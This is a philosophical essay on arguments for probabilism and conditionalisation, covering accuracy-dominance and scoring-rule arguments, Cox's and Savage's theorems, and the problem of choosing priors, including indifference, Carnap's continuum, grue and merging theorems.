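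Some philosophers had earlier tried to measure accuracy by calibration. You are perfectly calibrated if, for each credence you assign, the proportion of true propositions among those you assign it to equals that credence, so that exactly half of those given 0.5 are true. Joyce objected with a case of four propositions, the first two true and the others false. Someone who gives each a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Someone with credences of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0 is not, although each of their credences is closer to the truth.

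### A more accurate alternative

The person with credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain could have done better on the Brier score whatever the weather.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.1525 | 1.0525 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

One set of credences accuracy-dominates another when it is closer to the truth however the world turns out. The better pair here is the nearest point on the line of credences that sum to 1, which comes from the geometrical proof of the Dutch book theorem. The step to that point is at right angles to the line, so by Pythagoras' theorem it reduces the squared distance to each end of the line by the square of its own length. The ends of the line represent the two ways the world could turn out, so the gain is 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125 in both cases.

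The method also works for the person whose credences are 0.3 in a red ball, 0.3 in a white one and 0.5 in "red or white". Raising the third credence by 1/30 and lowering each of the others by 1/30 reduces the person's score by about 0.0033, whether the ball is red, white or some other colour.

De Finetti already knew this result for squared distances. He imagined a miser who must announce numbers and then pay a penalty that depends on their squared distance from the truth values, so his version was still about money. Joyce had to show that the result holds for accuracy itself, not just for one convenient penalty. He laid down six conditions on any reasonable measure of inaccuracy. One is that moving a single credence closer to the truth always reduces inaccuracy. Another is that the set of credences halfway between two equally inaccurate sets must be less inaccurate than either, which Joyce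 motivated by saying that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". He proved that on any measure meeting all six conditions, every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability is accuracy-dominated by one that obeys them.

In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved a similar theorem from different conditions, which Nielsen sets out in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization* (2021). Total inaccuracy must be the sum of the inaccuracies of the separate credences. Each credence's inaccuracy must depend only on its size and on whether the proposition is true, and must vary continuously with the credence. The measure must also be strictly proper. Under these conditions, every set of credences that breaks the laws is dominated by one that obeys them, and no set that obeys them is dominated.

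The second half of this theorem plays the same role as the converse Dutch book theorem, and its proof takes one step. Suppose your credences obey the laws and some rival set is at least as accurate in every possible case. Then the rival's expected inaccuracy, calculated with your own credences, can't be higher than yours, but strict propriety requires it to be higher, so no such rival exists.

The argument needs no bookie and no assumption about the value of money. It also avoids Hedden's question of what an incoherent person would pay for a ticket, because we can compare the scores without calculating anything from that person's credences. Joyce rejected an earlier proposal by Roger Rosenkrantz because it lacked this advantage. Rosenkrantz asked people to minimise expected inaccuracy, but an expectation makes clear sense only for someone whose credences already obey the laws of probability.

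Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson worried about cases where the evidence supports one of the original credences. Suppose you know that the chance of rain is 0.75, so the Principal Principle requires a credence of 0.75 in rain, and your credence in no rain is 0.30. If you keep the 0.75, lowering the 0.30 makes you less accurate if it stays dry, and raising it makes you less accurate if it rains, so no such pair dominates yours. Your evidence therefore forbids every pair that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* answers a related worry, about people who think credences should be proportional to the evidence, by noting that there are accuracy arguments for the Principal Principle too. If these succeed, respect for evidence is not a separate aim that can compete with accuracy. But the dominance argument then depends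 on them and can't settle this case alone.

### Does the score assume the conclusion?

The strongest objection to the programme concerns the choice of accuracy measure. Norton (2021), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, replaced the exponent 2 in the Brier score with other numbers and checked which credences scored best. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and you must have the same credence in each. Your score is then the same whichever occurs, so one credence is best in every case.

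| Exponent | Best credence in each outcome | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 2.01 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 1.243 |

Only an exponent of exactly 2 favours credences that sum to 1. All of these measures reward higher credences in truths and lower credences in falsehoods, and they differ only in how they balance the two. Norton concludes that very little follows from accuracy alone, and that the rest of the result comes from the choice of score. He adds that the people who designed strictly proper scores assumed that forecasts were probabilities, which was harmless for grading forecasters but not for proving that credences must be probabilities. For example, someone with credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation who minimises their average Brier penalty, weighted by those credences, will report 0.714 and 0.286 instead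 of their actual credences.

Norton also argues more generally that any proof that credences must be probabilities needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion, so he expects to find the conclusion hidden among them. But the premises of every valid argument are jointly at least as strong as its conclusion. Circularity is a problem only if our sole reason to accept the premises is that we already accept the conclusion.

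Joyce's original conditions do badly by that test. Among these power scores, only the one with exponent 2 satisfies the condition he called Symmetry, and his reasons for that condition were thin. In 2009 he conceded that his conditions were "not all well justified" and gave a different defence, which supports strict propriety. He argued that, for any assignment of probabilities to some outcomes, a person could have evidence that makes those probabilities the right credences. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair should have a credence of 1/6 in each face. If a measure of accuracy led this person to expect other credences to be more accurate, it would give them a reason to abandon the credences that their evidence supports.

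Norton replies that if a measure must allow every set of probabilistic credences, it should in fairness allow other kinds too, and no measure can allow them all. Leitgeb and Pettigrew had raised a similar doubt in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010), asking why one of Joyce's 2009 conditions should give this privilege only to probability functions.

Joyce's premise still does not establish his conclusion. He assumes that people with certain evidence, such as known chances, are permitted to have credences that obey the laws of probability, and he concludes that everybody must. A person could accept the premise while undecided about the conclusion. But if non-probabilistic credences were just as good as probabilistic ones, we should be able to describe evidence that calls for them. It is hard to think of any that calls for a credence of 0.414 in each of three outcomes when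 you know that exactly one will occur.

Norton's best candidate comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief functions, in which someone completely ignorant can assign 0 to each individual outcome. But on his own account, such a 0 can mark the bottom of an interval that runs up to 1, so it is not an estimate that the outcome is false. The accuracy argument then has no force against the ignorant person, because it applies only to people who accept that a credence is a single best estimate of a truth value. A later section discusses whether we should always have such estimates.

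### Expected accuracy and learning

In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the programme to learning. They considered a person whose credences obey the laws of probability and who must choose a plan for responding to evidence before learning which member of an evidence partition is true. They proved that, on any strictly proper measure, conditionalising has lower expected inaccuracy than every other plan.

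In the forecast example from the previous section, your credence in rain, given a forecast of rain, is 0.6, but you plan to adopt a credence of 0.5 if rain is forecast. By your present credences, the expected squared distance from the truth, given that forecast, is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for a credence of 0.6 and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. You therefore expect your plan to make you less accurate than adopting 0.6 would.

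The proof uses strict propriety once for each piece of evidence. We score the credences you plan to adopt on learning E only in the possibilities where E is true, because you won't adopt them in any others. Within those possibilities, your present credences are proportional to c(H|E), your credences conditional on E. Since the measure is strictly proper, only the conditional credences minimise expected inaccuracy there. Norton's objection has less force here, because the theorem applies only to people who already obey the laws of probability.

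Like Good's theorem, this result ranks plans, but it does not show why you should still judge your options by this afternoon's credences once you have heard the forecast. Pettigrew points out that you now know those credences were defective, since they left you uncertain about something you have since learned.

If we ignore this difficulty and use the old credences anyway, the Brier score can give the wrong answer. Condi, the meteorologist in the previous section, had credences of 60 per cent in Panama City and 20 in Pensacola, the two Florida towns. Suppose she learns that the hurricane hit Florida. She wants new credences that make this certain and that, by her old credences, have the lowest expected inaccuracy over all four towns. With the Brier score, these are 70 per cent for Panama City and 30 for Pensacola, whereas conditionalising gives 75 and 25. The squared distances from her old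 credences are smallest when she divides the 20 per cent she gave the other two towns equally between Panama City and Pensacola, but conditionalising divides it in proportion to her old credences in them.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew avoid this by having Condi average only over the possibilities that her evidence leaves open, which gives 75 and 25. Gallow objects that this average is not an expected value, since the weights don't sum to 1. He reaches the same answer by arguing that learning E is a reason to stop caring how accurate your credences would be if E were false. Rooyakkers's *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance* (2024) uses this idea in a dominance argument for actually conditionalising, as opposed to planning to. All of these arguments need the extra premise that evidence changes which possibilities matter, which is plausible but doesn't follow from considerations of accuracy alone.

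### Dominance for plans

R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew had another objection to the argument from expected accuracy. Choosing an option with lower expected value may be unwise, but it isn't inconsistent, because the option might still turn out better. In 2020 they therefore looked for a dominance argument. They assessed your present credences and your plan as one package, and measured its inaccuracy by adding the inaccuracy of your present credences to that of the credences you would adopt under the plan.

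In the forecast example, we can score your credences in three possibilities: a forecast of rain followed by rain, a forecast of rain followed by a dry day, and no forecast of rain. Your present credences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and you plan to have a credence of 0.5 in rain if the forecast predicts it. A rival package has present credences of 4/15, 7/30 and 1/2 and a plan to conditionalise, which means moving to a credence of 8/15 in rain if the forecast predicts it. In both packages, if rain isn't forecast, you become certain that it wasn't.

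| Total inaccuracy | Rain forecast, it rains | Rain forecast, it stays dry | No rain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your package | 1.280 | 1.480 | 0.380 |
| The rival | 1.278 | 1.478 | 0.376 |

The rival is more accurate in every case. If the forecast predicts rain and it stays dry, 0.5 is closer to the truth than 0.6. The rival has to change your present credences as well as your plan, because no other plan is more accurate in every case when your present credences stay fixed. The argument therefore shows that the two parts of the package conflict, but not which one is at fault.

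Adding scores in this way is open to the objection Christensen made to Dutch strategies. Suppose two people have credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in rain. Their squared distances from the truth add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains, and would add up to 0.50 if both had a credence of 0.5. That doesn't make either of them irrational. Briggs and Pettigrew can reply, as in the last section, that you hold your credences and your plan at the same time, but this reply again supports only a norm for plans.

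Briggs and Pettigrew claimed that packages that break the laws of probability are at least weakly dominated, which means that some rival is never less accurate and is sometimes more accurate. They also claimed that packages with a plan that isn't conditionalising are strongly dominated, which means that some rival is always more accurate. Their third claim was that no package that obeys the laws and conditionalises is even weakly dominated, but Nielsen showed that this is false.

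In his counterexample, a card is red, white or blue, and you will learn only whether it is red. Your credence in red is 0, and your credences in white and blue are 1/2 each. You plan to keep these credences if you learn that the card isn't red, and to become certain that it is *white* if you learn that it is red. This plan is absurd, but it counts as conditionalising, because the ratio formula is undefined for evidence with a credence of zero and so any response is allowed. A plan to become certain of red would do equally well if the card is white or blue, and better if it is red. In that case the Brier score of your later credences, taken over all eight propositions about the card's colour, would be 0 instead of 4.

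The mistake matters because Briggs and Pettigrew condemned a package only when it is dominated by another that isn't itself even weakly dominated. Without their third claim, they had no guarantee that such a rival exists. Nielsen repaired the argument by adding a condition, named after the statistician David Blackwell, that you must plan to be certain of whatever you learn, even if you now give it a credence of zero. He proved that packages that obey the laws, conditionalise and meet this condition are never even weakly dominated. He also proved that for every package that doesn't conditionalise, some package of this kind is more accurate in every case, so the original conclusion stands.

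### Learning that you have learned

These theorems assume that the propositions you might learn form a partition. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) argues that without this assumption, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalise on the proposition that you learned E, where E is everything you learned.

We can check this with Gallow's example of the green cube, the green sphere and the blue sphere. After you learn "green", conditionalising on it gives the cube and the green sphere credence 1/2 each, while conditionalising on having learned it gives them 2/3 and 1/3. If we weight the possibilities by their prior probabilities given that you would learn "green", the expected Brier score is 0.5 for the first response and 0.444 for the second.

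Her proof applies Greaves and Wallace's reasoning to propositions that state all you learned, which always form a partition. An object can be both green and a sphere, but "all I learned is that it is green" and "all I learned is that it is a sphere" can't both be true. When the possible pieces of evidence themselves form a partition and whatever you learn is true, you learn E exactly when E is true, so the two rules agree.

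Schoenfield claims only that this rule is rational if rational plans are those with the best expected accuracy. The rule requires that whenever you learn something, you become certain that you have learned it. This is demanding, since small children presumably learn that it is raining before they have any concept of learning. Someone can reject the requirement as unreasonable, but must then accept that accuracy, at least as we have been measuring it, doesn't settle how to respond to evidence.

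Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that the trouble comes from treating conditionalisation as a plan. We judge a plan in advance by how well things will go if we carry it out. We carry out a plan for evidence E only if we learn E, so we should evaluate it supposing that we learn E, as Schoenfield found. But we also carry it out only if we adopt the credences it recommends, so we should suppose that we adopt them too.

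Horowitz illustrates the second step with a pet shop. She is choosing between a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander, and she likes you to be right, so she will make her choice match your beliefs. If you are undecided about the salamanders, she will toss a coin between them. You learn that she chose a salamander. It seems sensible to have a credence of 0.5 that it is red, as conditionalising would recommend if you set aside her habit of matching your beliefs. But if you plan to become certain that it is red, carrying out the plan will make you right. Choosing plans for their accuracy would therefore lead you to become certain without any evidence that it is red.

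She concludes that conditionalising is a bad plan but a good disposition. We assess dispositions from the outside, so we can ask whether people respond coherently to what they have learned without assuming they know facts that they could foresee earlier but may not know at the time. Connie, who is disposed to conditionalise, becomes confident that the pet is green when she learns that it is a lizard. Donnie also thinks that lizards in this shop are green, but he is disposed to respond to the same evidence by becoming confident that the pet is blue, which is inaccurate given his own beliefs.

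The pet shop is a special case, because your credence affects what is true. Good's theorem has a similar exception for cases where looking changes what you look at, and defenders of conditionalisation could set both aside. But Horowitz's first step doesn't depend on such cases. It applies whenever learning E tells you more than E itself does. Her defence of the disposition also gives up part of the original ambition. We prefer Connie to someone who would use the extra information, and so be more accurate, because we have decided that people should respond only to what they learn. That view of rationality is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the aim of accuracy.

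### Cox's theorem

The American physicist Richard Cox took a different route in 1946, using neither bets nor accuracy. He asked what rules any system for reasoning about plausibility must follow if it is to agree with ordinary logic. His main assumptions were:

1. The plausibility of A, given some information C, is a real number, and logically equivalent propositions have the same plausibility.
2. The plausibility of not-A given C depends only on the plausibility of A given C.
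3. The plausibility of "A and B" given C depends only on the plausibility of B given C and the plausibility of A given both B and C.

Write F for the function in the third assumption. "A and B and D" is the same proposition however we group its parts, so F must give the same result whichever pair we combine first:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Cox showed that if F is smooth enough, the only solutions are disguised forms of multiplication. We can therefore rescale the plausibilities so that they obey the product rule,

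P(A & B|C) = P(A|B & C) × P(B|C),

and a similar argument about negation gives the sum rule, P(A|C) + P(not-A|C) = 1. These two rules yield the laws of probability for finite sets of propositions.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes based his view that probability extends logic to incomplete information on this theorem. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, follows Jaynes in arguing that Hume's problem dissolves once we ask only for consistent reasoning from the information we have. But this kind of consistency doesn't settle which plausibilities to start from, so it doesn't by itself give us a reason to expect the next loaf to nourish us.

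The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in the proof in 1999. He described a set of twelve possible worlds with plausibilities that satisfy Cox's assumptions but that no rescaling can turn into probabilities. The proof requires the equation for F to hold for all numbers in a range, but in a small set of propositions, the assumptions guarantee it only for the numbers that occur as plausibilities. The proof works if we assume there are enough propositions for their plausibilities to leave no gaps in the range. Defenders can justify this assumption by requiring the rules to still work when we add any number of coin tosses to the things we are reasoning about. This is a reasonable requirement for a general theory of reasoning, but someone with opinions about only a few propositions doesn't obviously have to meet it.

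Rescaling also weakens the conclusion. A person could have credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain and still satisfy all of Cox's assumptions. Raising these numbers to the power 1.09 gives 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to 1. If the same rescaling turns all their other credences into probabilities, then by Cox's standard they have only used unusual units. Under the Dutch book and accuracy arguments, these credences are faulty, because those arguments fix the scale by treating a credence as a price or as an estimate of a truth value.

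### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived credences from preferences, as Ramsey had, but in much more detail. He considered a person ranking acts, each of which would lead to some outcome in every possible state of the world. His axioms include the kind of consistency that Ramsey required, along with the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event E doesn't occur, the person's preference between them must not depend on what those shared outcomes are.

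Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all his axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility, using credences that obey the laws of probability. If the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs, only one set of credences fits the person's preferences. Savage's theorem, like Good's, doesn't involve a bookie.

The sure-thing principle also lets us define what you prefer supposing E is true, by comparing acts whose outcomes differ only if E is true. Savage's theorem implies that these conditional preferences are those of someone whose credence in each hypothesis H is c(H|E). You are dynamically consistent if, after learning E, your preferences are the ones you already had for that case. So a dynamically consistent person acts as if they conditionalise.

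In the forecast example, suppose that if the forecast predicts rain, someone will offer you a choice this evening between 55 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. This afternoon you prefer the ticket in that case, because you value it at 60 cents. If your credence in rain becomes 0.5 when you hear the forecast, you will take the 55 cents. Nobody has exploited you, but you have made a choice that you preferred not to make, even though all that has happened since is that the forecast predicted rain, the case your earlier preference was about.

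Philosophers have doubted that the theorem tells us about credences. Lyle Zynda pointed out that the same preferences fit more than one account of a person's mind. Someone might have credences equal to the squares of probabilities, such as 0.5625 in rain and 0.0625 in no rain, and take square roots before weighing up their options. They would make the same choices as a person with credences of 0.75 and 0.25. Savage's axioms therefore show only that a person with orderly preferences can be described as having probabilistic credences. To conclude that the person's credences obey the laws of probability, we must also assume that a credence is whatever serves as a weight in expected utility.

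The axioms are open to question too. The French economist Maurice Allais described a case in which many thoughtful people break the sure-thing principle. Given 100 numbered tickets, they prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11 and $1 million on the rest. But many of them prefer the gamble if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Savage made such choices himself when Allais first presented the problem, and later decided that they were a mistake. People who defend the choices say that certainty has a value of its own, which is lost when tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing.

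Dynamic consistency is a premise beyond Savage's axioms, which govern a person's preferences at one time. Someone who ranks acts using a credence of 0.6 in a claim one afternoon and 0.5 that evening can satisfy every axiom both times.

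## Where do the starting probabilities come from?

The arguments from betting and accuracy support probabilism and conditionalisation, but they don't determine which credences to start with. Suppose three people are about to observe ravens one at a time. Each has a credence of 1/2 that the first will be black, and each will conditionalise on what they see.

Ann gives equal credence to every possible sequence of colours. If there are 101 ravens and each is black or white, there are 2^101 sequences. After she sees 100 black ravens, only two sequences are still possible, one ending in black and one in white, and conditionalising keeps her credences in them equal. Ben has Laplace's prior, which treats every possible chance that a raven is black as equally probable. Cara is certain that the world contains 202 ravens, exactly half of them black, and that she will meet them in random order, so for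 her each black raven she sees leaves fewer black ones to come.

| Credence that the next raven is black | At the start | After 10 black ravens | After 100 black ravens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| Cara | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.010 |

Only Ben learns from experience in the way we expect, yet all three obey both norms. Nobody can make a Dutch book against any of them, and no other credences are sure to be more accurate than theirs. Some Bayesians also require a positive credence in every consistent proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this rule still allows priors that never generalise. Ann's prior is an example, since she gives every sequence a positive credence. The question of which priors people should have is called the problem of the priors.

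### Any coherent prior

Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti accept all three priors. The British philosopher Colin Howson defended this position in 2000 by comparing probability with deductive logic. Logic requires your beliefs to be consistent, but it doesn't supply your premises. Howson held that the laws of probability likewise require your credences to be consistent, and that your prior is a premise you bring to the inquiry. Ben's confidence about the next raven follows from his prior and his evidence, as a conclusion follows from its premises. The theory doesn't explain why he should have that prior, and Howson thought Hume had shown that nothing could.

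Each of the three priors also suits some situation. Ann's is right for tosses of a coin you know to be fair, and Cara's for cards dealt from a pack you know to be half red and half black. A rule that banned either prior would exclude the right one in one of these cases.

The subjective view gives less guidance than most people want. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, imagines that a random sample leads us to conclude that 17 per cent of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and asks how confident we should be that Cheesewright, who is 21, will develop one. On the subjective view, any credence is permissible, including one that ignores the sample. Williamson concludes that Howson offers at best a conditional logic of induction, for people whose priors already favour learning from samples.

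Howson could accept that description, but his defence gives up part of what the first section meant by "best". Even if a logic of consistency is well justified, it doesn't explain why Ben reasons better about ravens than Ann does.

### The principle of indifference

Objective Bayesians want further rules for priors. The oldest is the principle of indifference, which requires equal credences in two propositions if your evidence supports neither more than the other. If you know only that a die has six similar faces, your credence that any given face will land up should be 1/6.

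The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Ann was indifferent between sequences of colours, so her credence that all 101 ravens are black is 1/2^101. Ben was in effect indifferent between the possible numbers of black ravens, from 0 to 101, so his credence is 1/102. The principle by itself gives no reason to prefer either.

Spreading your credence evenly can give conflicting answers even when there are no cases to count, as in a geometrical example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from van Fraassen. Suppose you know only that the side of a square is between 1 and 4 cm long. How confident should you be that it is shorter than 2 cm? If you spread your credence evenly over lengths, the answer is 1/3. But the square's area is between 1 and 16 cm², and the side is shorter than 2 cm exactly when the area is less than 4 cm². If you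 spread your credence evenly over areas, you get 3/15, or 1/5. You can't have both credences in the same proposition without violating the laws of probability.

Roger White replied in 2010 that the contradiction comes from the judgements of equal support to which we apply the principle of indifference, and that these conflict before we assign any credences. Suppose your evidence equally supports a square's side being 1 to 2 cm and 2 to 3 cm long, which correspond to areas of 1 to 4 cm² and 4 to 9 cm². Suppose it also equally supports areas of 1 to 4 cm² and 4 to 7 cm². It follows that it supports "4 to 7" as much as "4 to 9", although the second range also includes areas of 7 to 9 cm², which are possible too. So at least one of the judgements is wrong, whether or not we accept the principle. The principle is therefore not the source of the contradiction, but we still don't know which judgement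 to give up.

E. T. Jaynes replied that if you know nothing about the scale of the square, your credences shouldn't change when you measure it in other units. That requires equal credences for equal ratios of length, so "1 to 2 cm" and "2 to 4 cm" get 1/2 each. Areas give the same result, since 1 to 4 and 4 to 16 cm² also cover equal ratios.

Jaynes's method replaces a vague appeal to ignorance with the exact condition that certain changes to the description of a problem should make no difference, but you have to decide which changes. If you thought that moving the zero of the ruler should make no difference, you would spread your credence evenly over lengths and get 1/3 again. For a square, a change of units may be the better choice, but the reason for choosing it has to come from what we know about squares and measurement.

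### Carnap's continuum and "grue"

Rudolf Carnap, who tried to compute degrees of support from the structure of a language, saw that Ann's prior makes learning impossible. In 1952 he proposed a whole family of priors that avoid this. He assumed, roughly, that your credence in the next thing being of a certain kind should depend only on how many things you have observed and how many were of that kind. If you have observed n things, m of them black, and your language distinguishes k kinds, your credence that the next is black should be

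(m + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where λ (lambda) is a number from 0 upwards. The formula averages the observed proportion, m/n, with the starting credence, 1/k, weighting them by n and λ. It is as if you had already made λ observations, divided evenly among the kinds.

With two kinds and 100 black ravens, λ = 2 gives Ben's credence of 101/102, and λ = 100 gives 0.75. As λ grows without limit, the credence approaches Ann's 1/2. If λ = 0, one black raven makes you certain that the next will be black. Williamson points out that because Carnap's theory doesn't fix λ, it allows any credence between 0.17 and 0.5 that Cheesewright will cough. Williamson also doubts the underlying assumption that the order of observations is irrelevant, which is usually reasonable only for outcomes that we believe to be physically independent.

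The value of k raises a separate problem, because it depends on the language. Suppose λ = 2 and you have seen one black raven. In a language with the kinds "black" and "not black", your credence that the next raven is black should be 2/3. In a language with "black", "white" and "some other colour", it should be 5/9, although you have seen the same bird.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a more disturbing example. Call a thing *grue* if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or nobody does and it is blue. Call it *bleen* if the colours are the other way round. Suppose you have examined 100 emeralds so far, all of them green and therefore also grue. In our language, with λ = 2, the formula gives you a credence of 101/102 that an emerald first examined in 2100 will be green. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", it gives the same credence that this emerald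 will be grue, which means blue.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define our words. To them, a thing is green if it is first examined before 2100 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen. The two languages are formally symmetric. Goodman concluded that we should generalise with "green" because people have used it successfully in past predictions, a fact about our history that no purely formal theory contains.

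A Bayesian can prefer "all emeralds are green" to "all emeralds are grue" without a theory of language. Both hypotheses entail everything observed before 2100, so conditionalising on those observations never changes the ratio of their probabilities, and the preference comes entirely from the prior. Williamson accepts some dependence on language because credences belong to people, who have languages. That answer suits credences better than it suits Carnap's original project of finding degrees of support that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

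### Do the priors wash out?

Subjectivists also reply that differences between priors matter less as evidence accumulates. In the two-urn example, suppose one person starts with a credence of 0.9 in urn A and another with 0.01. They draw 20 balls, replacing each one, and get 15 black and 5 white. With ten more black balls than white, the draws multiply the odds on A by 3^10, or 59,049. Their credences are now 0.999998 and 0.998.

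David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose you give positive credence to every proposition about future observations that your friend does. Then your friend must be certain that, as you both conditionalise on the same growing evidence, the gap between your credences about everything still to come will approach zero. If your friend also gives positive credence to every such proposition that you do, you must be certain of this too. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir extended such results from predictions to hypotheses stated in a formal language. They assumed that the two people give zero credence to the same sentences, and that the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possibilities. Each person must then be certain that both their credences in any hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

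These merging theorems suggest that scientific objectivity might consist in agreement that people reach through shared evidence, whatever their starting points. The American philosopher Charles Peirce had a similar idea in 1877. But the theorems' assumptions exclude many disagreements, including the one that began this section. If the series of ravens could go on for ever, Ann is certain that the proportion of black ones will converge to exactly 1/2, and Ben is certain that it won't. Each gives zero credence to what the other is certain of, so the theorems don't apply, and as the black ravens accumulate, their credences move further apart. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) describes the kind of compatibility that their priors lack as essentially necessary for merging.

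Even compatible people may take a long time to agree. Norton (2019), in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, points out that for any fixed body of evidence, you can get any posterior by choosing a suitable prior. After the 20 draws, for example, someone who started with odds of about 6 million to one against urn A would still have a credence of only 0.01 in it. The theorems guarantee that this person will eventually change their mind, but they put no limit on how long that will take.

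Each person is also certain, according to their own prior, that they will come to agree, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) describes more exactly how agreement depends on the data for people whose priors a computer could calculate. Roughly, all priors sufficiently similar to a given prior come to make the same predictions on exactly those sequences of data that satisfy every computable statistical law the given prior implies.

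### Certain of success

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, objects that the theorems require an arrogant confidence ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He imagines seeing an endless string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and asking, for example, whether every digit is 0 from some point on. No finite number of digits can settle this, so it seems sensible to be open-minded. Belot takes that to mean that, whatever you have seen so far, some further digits would raise your credence in "yes" to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2.

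An opponent who knows your prior can exploit this by showing you digits that raise your credence above 1/2, then digits that lower it below 1/2, and so on without end. You would never stop changing your mind, yet the convergence theorems imply that you have zero credence in seeing any such string.

Belot also shows that these strings are far from rare by one topological standard of size. By this standard, a collection of strings is negligible if you can assemble it from a list of smaller collections, where for each smaller collection, any finite run of digits has some continuation that rules it out. The strings on which an open-minded person succeeds are negligible in this sense, although the person is certain that the string is one of them.

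Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that topology concerns closeness, not rational confidence, and that the two have no reason to agree. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* supports him with an example. If you toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach 1/2 with probability 1, yet the sequences in which it does so are topologically negligible. That is no reason to think the proportion will probably fail to settle. But Belot needs only the weaker claim that a person facing a hard question can reasonably have some doubt about ever answering it, whereas Bayesians must be as confident of success there as when they are estimating the bias of a coin.

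Adam Elga's *Bayesian humility* offers a way to permit such doubt. The convergence theorems rely on Kolmogorov's extension of additivity to infinite series. Bayesians who reject this extension, as de Finetti did, can be less than certain that their opinions will converge to the truth. But they then can't use the merging theorems in their usual form to answer the charge that priors are arbitrary. Elga argues that this doesn't make them more vulnerable to the charge, which is plausible if the theorems were a weak answer anyway.

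Zaffora Blando finds that the problem depends on what you are trying to learn. If a finite amount of data can settle the question, or if you are estimating something like a temperature ever more precisely, you will converge to the truth on every string, as long as your prior doesn't rule out any finite run of digits. For complex enough questions, there are always cases like Belot's.

### Success in every possibility

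Formal learning theory, which the philosopher Kevin Kelly did much to develop, instead requires a method to reach the truth in every possibility that the inquirer's background assumptions allow, even those to which someone assigns zero probability.

If you are asked whether all the ravens in an unlimited series are black, you can answer "yes" until you see one of another colour, and "no" from then on. You will end up with the right answer in every possible series, though you may never be sure that you have reached it.

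Bayesians can turn this standard into a rule that priors must make credence in the true answer eventually become high and stay high, whichever possibility is actual. Ann and Ben break this rule because they give zero credence to the law that all ravens are black, so they would never come to believe it even if it were true. The earlier prior that gave the law a credence of 0.1 satisfies the rule.

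The rule also excludes some priors that look open-minded. As Belot recounts, the statistician David Freedman proved in 1963 that for a chance process with finitely many outcomes, such as rolling a die, any prior that gives some credence to every small range of possible chances will almost surely lead to the truth, whatever the chances are. This guarantee fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses about the chances, there is then a prior that doesn't exclude the first but will make someone who holds it ever more confident of the second if the first is true.

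Learning theorists can prove that no method answers Belot's question about the string of digits correctly in every possible case, because an opponent can defeat any method in much the same way. They conclude that the question is too hard without further assumptions, whereas an orthodox Bayesian has to be certain of eventually answering it correctly.

Convergence alone doesn't favour "green" over "grue", since someone who bets on grue can switch in 2100 and still reach the truth. Oliver Schulte showed in 1999 that we can favour green by also limiting how often we change our minds. Suppose emeralds are either all green, or green up to some number and blue afterwards, where the number could be anything. If you expect green until you see a blue emerald, you will change your mind at most once. If you start by expecting blue after the tenth emerald, you may have to switch to "all green" when the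 eleventh is green, and switch again when a later one is blue.

The usual objection is that convergence may take too long. Someone could ignore the first million ravens, start learning from the next one, and still reach the truth in every possibility. Defenders reply that convergence is a minimum requirement, which we can combine with others. That seems right, but convergence alone doesn't settle what Ben should believe after 100 ravens.

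### Can any calculus be complete?

Norton believes that the search for the right prior will never end, because no set of formal rules can account for all inductive support. A complete account, as he defines it, would calculate how strongly any proposition supports any other from the deductive relations between them alone.

Deductive relations are highly symmetrical. Suppose two basic possibilities, a1 and a2, exclude each other. Each entails "a1 or a2", and neither entails the other, so swapping their names would leave every deductive relation the same. A complete calculus must therefore give them equal support.

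But we can always divide a possibility into finer ones. If there are two possibilities, a1 and a2, and we split a1 into 99 cases, it makes up 99 of 100 possibilities, and we would expect it to have much more support than a2. If we split a2 instead, we would expect the reverse. Norton takes an example from Keynes. You know that someone is from Australia or New Zealand but have no idea which, so your credence in each should be 1/2. But if you list the North and South Islands of New Zealand separately, each of the three possibilities should get 1/3.

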